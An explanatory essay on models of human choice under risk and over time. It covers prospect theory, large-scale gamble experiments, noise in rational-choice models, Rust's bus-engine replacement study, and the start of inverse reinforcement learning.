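The main theories of how people value gambles form a ladder, in which each one contains the one before it:

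Expected value = Σ p × x

Expected utility = Σ p × u(x)

Prospect theory = Σ w(p) × u(x)

Here x is an amount of money and p is its probability. Suppose someone can choose between $4 for certain and a coin flip that pays $9 or $1. The flip pays $5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money gets a utility of 2 from the $4 and an average of 2 from the flip, so they are indifferent. The curve of their utility function makes them more cautious. If the utility function is a straight line, maximising expected utility gives the same choices as maximising expected value.

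Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds a second curve, w(p), for how much weight a person gives to a probability. It also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, use a common version of the two curves (with different letters):

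u(x) = x^a for gains, and −λ × (size of the loss)^b for losses

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The exponents a and b typically lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The number λ measures loss aversion and is around 2.25, so if a and b are equal, losing $10 counts for a bit more than twice as much as winning $10. Tversky and Kahneman estimated c at 0.61 for gains. If c is 1, w(p) equals p, and prospect theory with a fixed reference point is equivalent to expected utility.

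With c at 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 10% chance 0.186, an 11% chance 0.195 and an 89% chance 0.699. Small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less. We can now redo Allais's choices with these weights:

A over B: 1 > 0.186 × v + 0.699, so v < 1.62

D over C: 0.186 × v > 0.195, so v > 1.05

Any v between 1.05 and 1.62 fits both choices, so they no longer contradict each other. Such a low v still requires a utility function that flattens out quickly, since exponents of 0.5 to 0.9 would put v between 2.2 and 4.3. But those exponents come from experiments with small prizes, which are a poor guide to how people feel about millions.

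Weighting each outcome separately can give a worse gamble a higher value. A single 10% chance of $10 gets a weight of 0.186. If we split it into ten 1% chances of slightly different amounts, all just under $10, the weights add up to 0.55. The model then predicts that the person will prefer the split version, although its prizes are all smaller. Tversky and Kahneman fixed this in 1992 with cumulative prospect theory, which applies the weighting curve to the chance of getting at least a given amount.

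A theory that includes others as special cases can always fit a set of choices at least as well as they can. A fair comparison therefore has to test the theories on choices that were not used to fit their curves.

### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison of this kind at the time. They collected people's choices online for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier data set, and paid participants according to one of their choices. They had a neural network learn the whole utility curve from about 9,000 of the pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a formula for the curve and estimated only a number or two. For prospect theory, the model learned the probability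 curve in the same way as the utility curve.

The learned curves closely resembled those theorists had proposed. Each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and gains and losses had different slopes. The probability curve overweighted medium and low probabilities, though much less than in most earlier work on prospect theory.

Peterson and colleagues then counted how often each model favoured the gamble that most participants chose.

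| Model | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned utility and probability curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

The expected-utility model in the table uses the noisy-rational formula, with β fitted to the data, so it is not a pure model of a perfectly rational chooser. But the noise can't directly affect the percentage in the table, because the formula gives the better option a probability above one half at any positive β. In about 81% of problems, then, a perfectly rational chooser with the learned utility curve would pick the option most people picked. That is a good score for a baseline, given that a coin flip would get 50%, although this chooser represents a group and may not resemble anyone in it.

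The best available figure for plain expected value uses a different measure. In the same collection of online choices, the share of people choosing each gamble varies from problem to problem, and Zhu, Yan and Griffiths calculated how much of this variation each model could explain. Expected value explained 31.6%, prospect theory 51.5% and a neural network 82.7%. The expected-value model also allowed for noise, since they fitted a smooth curve from the difference in expected value to the share of choices. They fitted the network to the same choices it was explaining, which inflates the scores of flexible models. On a set of only 270 laboratory problems, the same kind of network reached 97.8%, which probably reflects a good deal of memorising.

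The ladder looks rather different under the two measures. Counting majorities gives a 51 to 49 split the same weight as a 99 to 1 split, so a model can predict the majority well and still be far off about how many people will choose each gamble.

Peterson and colleagues also tried models with flexibility between that of prospect theory and the unconstrained network. Letting a gamble's payoffs and probabilities combine in any way improved prediction more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. The largest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the gamble it was paired with. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted these data better than prospect theory did.

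### Where the richer models gained

Many of the richer models' gains were on problems where people's choices seem easy to predict without a theory. Peterson and colleagues found that the simpler models fell furthest behind on pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and on pairs that offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

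The noisy-rational formula helps to explain the failure on the easy problems. Suppose utility is simply dollars and β is 0.1. If a person chooses between $11 and $10, the utility gap is 1, and the formula predicts that they take the $11 only 52% of the time. If they choose between $50 and a coin flip for $110 or nothing, the gap is 5, and the formula predicts that they take the flip 62% of the time. So it predicts more mistakes in the choice that anyone can get right at a glance. Raising β would fix the first prediction but make the formula predict far too much consistency in the second choice. Real people's choices depend on how easily they can see which option is better, and the utility gap is an imperfect guide to that.

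When one gamble is plainly worse than the other, the mixture of theories predicts that a fixed share of people will choose it anyway. For all other problems, it blends two utility curves and two probability curves. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other is loss-averse. One probability curve takes probabilities at face value, and the other overweights small ones. The blend depends on the pair of gambles, especially on the largest and smallest outcomes and how spread out the outcomes are.

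This model is almost as accurate as the unconstrained network and much easier to understand. People's choices look like noisy expected-utility maximisation, the rational baseline, on some problems and more like prospect theory on others, so it may be a mistake to ask which theory is true of people in general. The model's advantage over prospect theory is smaller for individuals, however. After Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to each participant, its mean squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory.

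### More cautious, but predicted to gamble more

Expected utility models with added noise can predict that a more risk-averse person takes the risky option more often, as Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2011 and Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018. This matters when researchers use the fitted models to measure how cautious someone is.

The choice between $4 for certain and a coin flip for $9 or $1 shows this. Suppose three people each have a β of 20 and a utility function that is a different power of the money.

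| Utility function | Certain amount they find as good as the flip | Predicted to take the flip |
|---|---|---|
| x^0.44 | $3.87 | 37% |
| x^0.25 | $3.48 | 28% |
| x^0.1 | $3.19 | 37% |

The middle column shows that caution increases from top to bottom. All three people prefer the $4 and, without noise, would take it every time. With noise, the most cautious person gambles more often than the person one row up.

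This happens because small exponents bring all the utilities closer together. With x^0.25, the $4 has a utility of 1.414 and the flip averages 1.366, a gap of 0.048. With x^0.1, the utilities are 1.149 and 1.123, a gap of 0.026. The person with the smaller exponent prefers the $4 more strongly in money terms, but in the model their smaller utility gap implies they are closer to indifferent. Economists often divide the power function by its exponent, which moves the reversal to more cautious people but does not get rid of it.

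The same numbers also make it hard to infer preferences from choices. An observer who sees someone take the flip 37% of the time, and who knows that β is 20, still can't tell whether the flip is worth $3.87 or $3.19 to that person. Other choices could settle this, but a careless analyst might report that a very cautious person is barely cautious.

Wilcox fixes this by measuring each gap relative to the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. With utility rescaled so that $1 is always 0 and $9 is always 1, and with β set to 10, the three people take the flip 46%, 34% and 26% of the time, which is the right order. Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the randomness into the preferences. The person's exponent varies from one choice to the next, and the person chooses perfectly given the current exponent. Someone whose exponents tend to be lower then always gambles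 less.

A person whose utility exponent varies from choice to choice would still never take $10 over $11, because every exponent they might have favours the $11. Real people do sometimes choose a plainly worse gamble, so the model must also allow for mistakes. Choices seem to reflect both varying tastes and mistakes, and a single β has to represent both.

This matters to anyone who wants to infer a person's attitude to risk from the fitted curve. It doesn't undermine Peterson and colleagues' percentages, which depend only on how well the models predict.

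### Students in a laboratory and workers online

The participants in Peterson and colleagues' experiment may also have been unusually erratic. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the online data with choices by 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities. They trained neural networks on one set and tested them on the other.

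A network trained on the laboratory choices predicted the share of people choosing each gamble with a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 points on the online problems. Networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory problems than on online ones. Since even the larger data set did not produce a model that transferred well, Thomas and colleagues conclude that laboratory and online participants behaved differently.

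Most of the difference they could explain concerned how clearly one gamble was better than the other. They looked at stochastic dominance, where one gamble gives at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. In their example, one gamble pays $12 or $14 with a 5% chance each and $96 otherwise. The other pays $12 with a 10% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $96 otherwise. The first dominates, but most people would need a moment to see it. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, the share ranged from 62% to 97%.

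Thomas and colleagues then added two kinds of noise to the network trained on the laboratory data. They assumed that some online participants guessed at random and that the rest chose like the laboratory participants but less precisely. The model fit best with 27.6% of people guessing. If 95% of people in the laboratory would choose a gamble, this model predicts that 76% of people online would choose it. The adjustment cut the typical error on the online problems from about 17 to 12 points and closed more than half of the gap to a network trained on the online data.

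Nobody observed these participants guessing, so the 27.6% is only the value that makes the model fit best. It is still a reason for caution in interpreting what the richer models learned. A flexible network that predicts online choices well has learned something about both risk and how people behave when they click through problems for pay.

This criticism applies less to the figures for majority choices. Random guessing pulls every split towards 50–50 without changing which gamble is more popular, apart from chance reversals in close problems. So it can't be the main reason the expected-utility model mispredicts the majority choice in nearly one problem in five. However, it could account for much of the apparent carelessness with dominated gambles, where richer models gained the most.

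### Predicting choices with machine learning

Psychological theory remained useful even with more data. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), built a hybrid called BEAST-GB, which feeds quantities from an existing psychological model, BEAST, into a standard machine-learning algorithm. BEAST starts from the expected value of each gamble and adds the results of four kinds of simulated guesses about how the gambles might turn out. BEAST-GB won a 2018 open competition to predict human choices and also beat deep neural networks on large data sets. BEAST on its own had fallen behind Peterson and colleagues' best network once there was enough data, so the theory was more useful as an input to machine learning than as a model by itself.

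Expected value can also enter a model of choice through its training data. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a small language model exclusively on a million calculations of the kind needed to work out expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They then used the model's internal representation of each gamble to predict people's choices. These predictions explained 70.8% of the variation in the online data, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory. The representations also distorted values and probabilities in roughly the way prospect theory does.

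They suggest that people's departures from rational choice might largely be arithmetic errors, which would mean that people try to maximise expected value but get the sums slightly wrong. The evidence for this is indirect. The step from the model's representations to human choices was fitted to human data, with hundreds of adjustable numbers. A version trained on sums with the answers removed and the signs scrambled still explained 61.4%, so a large part of the model's success doesn't depend on learning to calculate expected values correctly.

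*Centaur* (2025) is a large language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, which cover far more than gambling. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing psychological models, and it also generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new tasks. Predicting new participants is easier than predicting new problems, since the training data may already include other people's answers to the same question.

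Critics, including Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, argue that Centaur explains little even where it predicts well. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also tested Centaur's training method on gambles alone. They used it to train a much smaller language model on verbal descriptions of about 13,000 of the online problems, then tested the model on 1,462 others. Its typical error was about 12 percentage points, and they cite errors of about 14 points for prospect theory with learned curves and 11 for the mixture of theories. Those two figures come from Peterson and colleagues' own tests, so small differences don't mean much, but there is no sign here that a language model captures anything about gambling that the mixture of theories misses.

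Zhu, Xie and colleagues also trained a version to write out its reasoning before predicting, and rewarded it for predictions close to what people had chosen. It was about as accurate as the Centaur-style version. One test problem offered $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people took it. On problems like this, the model compared the expected values and then discussed how people feel about risk.

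To check whether the written reasoning reflected the training data, the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a simulated expected-value maximiser, and the reasoning changed to match. This is a good use of a perfectly rational chooser, because the right explanation of its choices is known in advance. The test doesn't show that the explanations of human choices are correct, since many explanations could lead to the same 71%.

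Richer models also make it harder to find out what people want. The expected-utility model includes a utility curve, which an observer can apply to a new decision. Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network gives only the probability that people will pick one gamble over another, without assigning either gamble a value of its own. Prospect theory lies in between. It has a utility curve, but the observer has to decide how to interpret its probability curve. Someone who acts as if a 1% chance were a 5% chance may be misjudging the odds, which a helpful adviser would correct for, or may care about long shots for their own sake, which the adviser should respect.

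### Would people take these choices back?

Allais tried his problem on the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1952, when Savage was about to publish the standard defence of expected utility. Savage gave the pair of answers that contradicts the theory. After thinking it over, he changed one of them and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought a reasonable person could stand by both answers.

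Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested which of the two views ordinary people share. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice as simple pictures, including transitivity, independence and branch independence. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them, with real money at stake, or to make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to follow each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 10% accepted those.

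Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. People who wanted to follow a rule were no more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. A second experiment, with 500 people online, looked only at independence.

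| Percentage of violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Independence, laboratory | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31 | 22 | 41 |

Overall, the results for the six rules support Savage's view. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that the choices had been mistakes, though they do not claim that all violations are mistakes.

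The results for independence, the axiom behind expected utility, are much weaker. Participants in the laboratory left nearly half of the conflicts unresolved. Online, people who had accepted the opposite of independence were just as willing to change their choices to fit that rule as people who had accepted independence were to fit theirs, so at least some of them may have been deferring to a rule because they had already picked it. Participants who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, which also counts against the idea that violating it is simply a failure to think.

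Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to change their choices to follow a rule than to follow its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa should also pick tea when cocoa is not available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the menu rule, though the effect was smaller. They found no such evidence for independence or branch independence, but they had only 22 violations of branch independence to analyse.

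Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other rules are harder to understand, so that people don't recognise a violation even when someone points it out. They could be right, but then when someone leaves a conflict alone, we learn little about whether they meant it.

Another 2026 experiment supported Allais's view more strongly. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that offering absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look better than they were, so they left out the opposites. They also let everyone revise all their choices, including people who had never accepted the rules. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

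They also chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In one of them, a single random draw settles what both lotteries would have paid:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery dominates the second, because both give a 20% chance of €30 and the first gives a slightly better chance of €9. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that they could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with a version of this choice, 42% of people took the dominated lottery. Expected utility can't represent this kind of regret if outcomes are just sums of money. One could count the regret as part of the outcome, but then the theory would again rule out much less.

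Herweg and colleagues tested branch independence, the principle that Allais's choices break, but not independence in general. More people violated branch independence intentionally than by mistake. The same was true of transitivity. That result conflicts with the earlier ones, perhaps because these lotteries made regret so easy to anticipate.

So an observer has some grounds for treating a choice that changes with an irrelevant menu item as a mistake, and for correcting for it when inferring what the person wants. But many people stand by their choices in Allais's problem even after seeing that they conflict with expected utility. An observer who corrects those choices may be replacing the person's preferences with ones that fit the theory.

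## A bus-fleet manager treated as perfectly rational

People in gambling experiments usually have little at stake and little time to learn. The economist John Rust wanted someone with good reasons to choose well, so he studied Harold Zurcher, who had maintained the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, for more than 20 years. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust treated Zurcher as a perfectly rational chooser and tried to infer from his decisions what an ageing engine cost him.

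Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine and do the usual maintenance, or put in a rebuilt one. A replacement cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and $7,500 on the older ones. Waiting delayed that expense, but a worn engine needed more repairs and was more likely to break down with passengers on board.

Zurcher gave Rust mileage readings and repair records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. The engines Zurcher replaced had run for more than five years and 200,000 miles on average, but their mileage ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. He replaced engines on the 1979 buses about 57,600 miles earlier than on the 1975 buses, even though the newer engines cost a quarter more to replace. Rust had no records of running costs or breakdowns, so he had to infer those costs from 8,156 monthly decisions about whether to replace an engine in the 104 newest buses.

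### One cut-off mileage, or reasons the observer can't see

Let c(x) be the monthly cost of running a bus whose engine has done x miles, including the goodwill the company loses when the bus breaks down. Let RC be the cost of replacing the engine. Zurcher's two options are then worth

Keep: −c(x) + γ × (average value of next month, with mileage growing from x)

Replace: −RC − c(0) + γ × (average value of next month, with mileage growing from 0)

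Bellman's equation gives the value of next month, assuming that Zurcher will keep choosing well. A new engine lowers costs for years, so a forward-looking manager may replace an old one long before one month's running costs approach the price of a replacement.

If only mileage mattered, a perfectly rational manager would replace every engine at the same mileage. Replacements at both 82,000 and 387,000 miles don't fit that rule.

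Economists often deal with this by adding a random error to the predicted decision. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the analyst first assumes that the manager chooses optimally and then that he randomly fails to. Rust assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that were missing from the data. For example, a driver might have reported that the bus was running smoothly, a part might have failed, the service bays might all have been full, or the shop might have run out of rebuilt engines. Rust represented these reasons by adding an unseen amount, ε, to the value of each option. Zurcher always picks the option with the higher total value, but an observer who sees only the mileage will see him keep some engines and replace others with the same mileage.

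Economists call this a random utility model. McFadden (1972) developed it for single choices in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Rust extended it to sequences of choices, which economists call dynamic discrete choice.

### How unseen reasons produce the noisy-rational formula

Suppose a person picks option a whenever u(a) + ε(a) is greater than u(b) + ε(b) for every other option b. The observer can work out u but not ε, and needs to assume how ε varies. The standard assumption is that each option's ε is independent of the others and has an extreme-value distribution:

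P(ε ≤ z) = exp(−exp(−z))

This gives a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. To find how often the person picks a, first suppose that ε(a) equals some number z. Option a then beats option b if ε(b) is less than z + u(a) − u(b), which has probability

exp(−exp(−z) × exp(u(b) − u(a)))

Because the ε's are independent, the probability that a beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

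exp(−exp(−z) × R), where R = Σ exp(u(b) − u(a)) over all the rivals b

The observer doesn't know z, so they average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability density, exp(−z) × exp(−exp(−z)):

P(a) = ∫ exp(−z) × exp(−exp(−z) × (1 + R)) dz

Writing t for exp(−z) turns this into a standard integral:

P(a) = ∫ exp(−t × (1 + R)) dt, with t from 0 to infinity, = 1 / (1 + R)

Finally, multiplying the top and bottom by exp(u(a)) gives

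P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b))

where the sum now includes a itself. This is the noisy-rational formula with β = 1. If the unseen reasons vary half as much, β is 2. So β, which measured how careful the person is, now measures how much of their reasoning the observer can see. For sequences, Q takes the place of u, as before.

According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden also proved the converse, that if people's choices follow this formula, their unseen reasons must have the extreme-value distribution. Economists' choice of this distribution isn't based on evidence about people's real reasons. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and justify it by the computation it saves. Normally distributed reasons, for example, would not give such a simple formula.

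### A mistake or a good reason?

The derivation gives one formula two meanings, and putting money values on Zurcher's choices shows the difference. As in the tea example, choices alone don't fix the scale of utility (Bierlaire, *Derivation of the logit model*), but Rust knew what replacing an engine cost. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost was 11.7 in the model's units and the true figure was $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810.

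Take a bus for which, judging by mileage alone, keeping the engine is worth $2,430 more than replacing it. That is a gap of three units, so the probability that Zurcher replaces the engine this month is

1 / (1 + exp(3)) ≈ 4.7%

or about once in 21 such months. If the noise represents human error, each of these replacements wastes $2,430. If it represents unseen reasons, each was the right decision, because something Zurcher knew about made replacement better by more than $2,430.

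Now suppose the company considers a rule against replacing engines in this condition for the month.

| | Noise is error | Noise is unseen reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss or gain when Zurcher replaces the engine | loses $2,430 | gains $830 |
| Average effect of the rule, per bus | saves $115 | costs $39 |

If ε follows an extreme-value distribution with mean zero, the average value of the best option is ln Σ exp(u). Here that is 0.049 units, or $39, more than the value of always keeping the engine. The $830 is $39 divided by 4.7%, the share of months in which he replaces the engine.

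Both columns imply exactly the same choices, so more records of this kind would not help the company decide, but the garage diary might. If most of the surprising replacements followed a failed part, the company should probably not interfere with Zurcher's decisions.

Almost forty years after the bus study, Rawat and Rust compared this economic tradition with inverse reinforcement learning. Both use the same formula, but economists usually attribute the randomness in people's choices to reasons the researcher can't see. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume instead that people get a bonus for being unpredictable, measured by the entropy of their choices. Rawat and Rust find this odd as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone would care how unpredictable they are. In the economic model, the same bonus appears as the average value of the unseen reasons,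 which makes more sense.

They also mention that Matějka and McKay (2015) derived the formula from the effort of gathering information. In their model, a person decides how much to find out before choosing. A wrong choice may then be sensible, because finding out more would have taken more effort than it was worth.

When choices come in sequence, the two readings can also lead to different estimates of what the person wants. A manager who expects to have good unseen reasons in future should value the freedom to act on them. An early method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, instead treats the randomness as error and computes Q as if every later choice will be perfect and no unseen reasons will arise. If the reward function is flexible enough, both approaches can fit the same behaviour, but they will produce different reward estimates from it.

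Rust's version also assumed that, once we know the mileage, this month's unseen reasons don't help predict next month's. But a shortage of rebuilt engines could easily last longer than a month. Rust tested the assumption by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's. It did for the newer buses, but he found no strong evidence that it did for the older ones. He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

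### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust compared a forward-looking manager (γ = 0.9999 per month) with a short-sighted one (γ = 0), who compares only this month's costs. He assumed that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage, and for each model he chose the slope that best explained the decisions. His estimates, in dollars, are roughly as follows.

| Rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles | Forward-looking | Short-sighted |
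|---|---|---|
| Newer buses | $4 | $126 |
| 1975 buses | $1.70 | $70 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, but his table implies $3.91.) In the forward-looking model, running costs rise more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines sooner. But Rust inferred these costs from the replacements, so if Zurcher simply liked to keep the newest buses in the best condition, that preference would appear in the model as a higher running cost.

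The forward-looking model fit better. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, an advantage this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the older ones. Combining the groups lowers that probability to about 0.04%, but Rust found that the groups were too different to combine. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected an error in how the original program sorted the mileage readings and got almost the same test results.

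The test also depends heavily on the assumption that running costs follow a straight line. Under that assumption, the forward-looking model's log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was 2.36 higher than the short-sighted model's for the newer buses. The advantage fell to 0.11 when Rust allowed the cost curve to bend twice, and to zero when he allowed it any shape. A short-sighted manager whose running costs followed a suitable curve would have made the same decisions as a forward-looking one.

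The main evidence against the short-sighted model is how expensive it requires old buses to be. Monthly running costs would have to rise by $126 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Rust rejected this as implausible, a judgement that relies on knowledge of buses. He also asked Zurcher which of several curves best described his own behaviour. Zurcher picked ones in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles, as it does in the forward-looking model when costs rise linearly with mileage. In the short-sighted model, the chance rises above 20% for the older buses.

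Even with the straight-line cost function, Rust couldn't estimate precisely how patient Zurcher was. Values of γ from 0.98 to 0.999999 fit the data about equally well, because a less patient manager puts off replacements in much the same way as one who faces a higher replacement cost.

### Why patience is hard to infer

The log of the odds that Zurcher keeps an engine equals the value of keeping it minus the value of replacing it. Suppose this difference is 3, and next month is the last one that matters. Suppose also that starting next month with a new engine is worth 2 more than starting it with the old one. Keeping the engine must then be better this month by

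3 + 2γ

This is 3 for a manager who ignores the future and 4.8 for one with a γ of 0.9. Any other γ also fits if the analyst adjusts this month's rewards to match.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a general version of this. Once the analyst fixes the reward for one option, each value of γ has exactly one set of rewards for the other options that fits the choices. The same is true if the person knows they have present bias, a tendency to put extra weight on whatever happens now. So without further assumptions, the analyst can't detect this bias from a record of choices either.

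Economists who assume a γ in advance usually pick a plausible value such as 0.95, according to Abbring and Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). Another approach is to assume a formula for the rewards, as Rust did with his straight line. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that this generally determines γ, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the formula.

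A more convincing approach is to find something that changes the future without changing the present. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Patients in one plan paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost. Patients just below that limit paid the same for a prescription as patients well below it, but they were closer to the price rise. People who cut back before reaching the limit must have been looking ahead.

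This requires assuming that the drug itself was worth the same to patients at both levels of spending. Even then, more than one value of γ may fit. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, γ could be either 0.34 or 0.95, because caring a little about a large future difference can have the same effect as caring a lot about a small one. γ is easier to determine when one action resets everything, as replacing an engine does, because a single comparison of this kind can then be enough.

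Present bias is harder to detect. Its characteristic sign is a reversal of preference, as when someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Abbring and colleagues found that ordinary choice records give a fairly precise estimate of the combined effect of impatience and present bias, but little information about how much each contributes. They suggest looking for people who are willing to restrict their own future options, for example by locking away their savings.

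All these methods also assume a distribution for the unseen reasons. According to a result by Norets and Tang, cited by Abbring and Daljord, every γ from 0 up to 1 remains possible if the analyst allows almost any distribution.

Inferring rewards requires a separate assumption, because choices show only differences between options. Researchers usually treat the reward for one action in each state as known. Rust assumed that replacing an engine cost the same whatever its mileage. But worn engines may have fetched less as scrap. If so, the model would count the lost scrap value as part of the running costs and could still fit Zurcher's decisions perfectly. Its predictions would be wrong if the company moved the buses to longer routes, because it would not account for the engines losing scrap value faster each month.

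Some predictions don't depend on such assumptions, and Rawat and Rust describe research on how to tell which ones. They also cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if the discount factor is known.

### Engines at prices nobody has charged

Estimating Zurcher's preferences required many assumptions, but it let Rust change the engine price in the model, solve Zurcher's problem again and calculate how many engines he would buy. A record of how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage couldn't show how he would respond to a different price, because engine prices, like Danish car taxes, had hardly changed.

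The forward-looking and short-sighted models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price. The short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. γ therefore matters when forecasting replacements at a different price, which is the kind of forecast that justifies the method.

Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which forecasts of this kind were accurate. The studies estimated preferences from the control group in a field experiment and then predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a program that had learned to imitate demonstrations failed completely, but one that had inferred a reward from demonstrations could use that reward to learn to crawl.

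Economists can also use estimated preferences to calculate whether a policy would leave people better off, which they can't do from a record of behaviour alone. But these calculations need stronger assumptions than forecasts of behaviour do. Suppose a new garage roof makes the mechanics' work more pleasant by the same amount whether they keep an engine or replace it. The roof won't affect any decision about engines, so economists can't infer its value from those decisions. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) shows formally that changing the utility of every option in the same way can alter a policy's welfare effect without changing any choice probability.

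*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that analysts use the assumed distribution of unseen reasons twice, first to estimate preferences and then to predict behaviour under the new policy. A wrong assumption can therefore distort both the estimates and the predictions.

The assumption of correct beliefs is just as important. Suppose Zurcher overestimated how often old engines break down. Rust's model would attribute his early replacements to high running costs. It might still predict his response to a new engine price, because he would still hold the same mistaken belief. But it would overstate how much the company gained from replacing engines early, and it would not predict that Zurcher might wait longer if someone showed him the true breakdown rates.

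Rawat and Rust acknowledge that people can't be perfectly rational in general, since chess programs now beat every human player, and that little work has tried to distinguish an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs. They cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the players served suboptimally because they misjudged how the direction of a serve affected their chances. The researchers could infer those beliefs because they assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. Rust had no comparable way to know how much Zurcher minded stranding a busload of passengers.

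## Simulated navigators: assuming an optimal person, a noisy one, or learning the bias

Nobody could check Rust's estimates against what Zurcher wanted. Researchers can make that check with simulated people, because they choose the reward those people pursue.

Inverse reinforcement learning began by assuming that people's demonstrations were optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell looked for the rewards under which the demonstrations would be optimal.

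### Which rewards make behaviour optimal

Suppose the reward depends only on the state a person is in, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P be the table of probabilities of getting from each state to each other state when the person does what they usually do there. Someone who carries on as usual can then expect a discounted total, from each starting state, of

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

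where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Now let P(a) be the same table of probabilities for some other action a. Ng and Russell proved that the person's behaviour is optimal exactly when

(P − P(a)) (I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state and every other action. In words, the states that the usual action leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. It is enough to check single departures from the usual behaviour, because if none of them helps, no combination of them does either.

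Like the constant utility function, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because the left-hand side is then zero whatever the person does.

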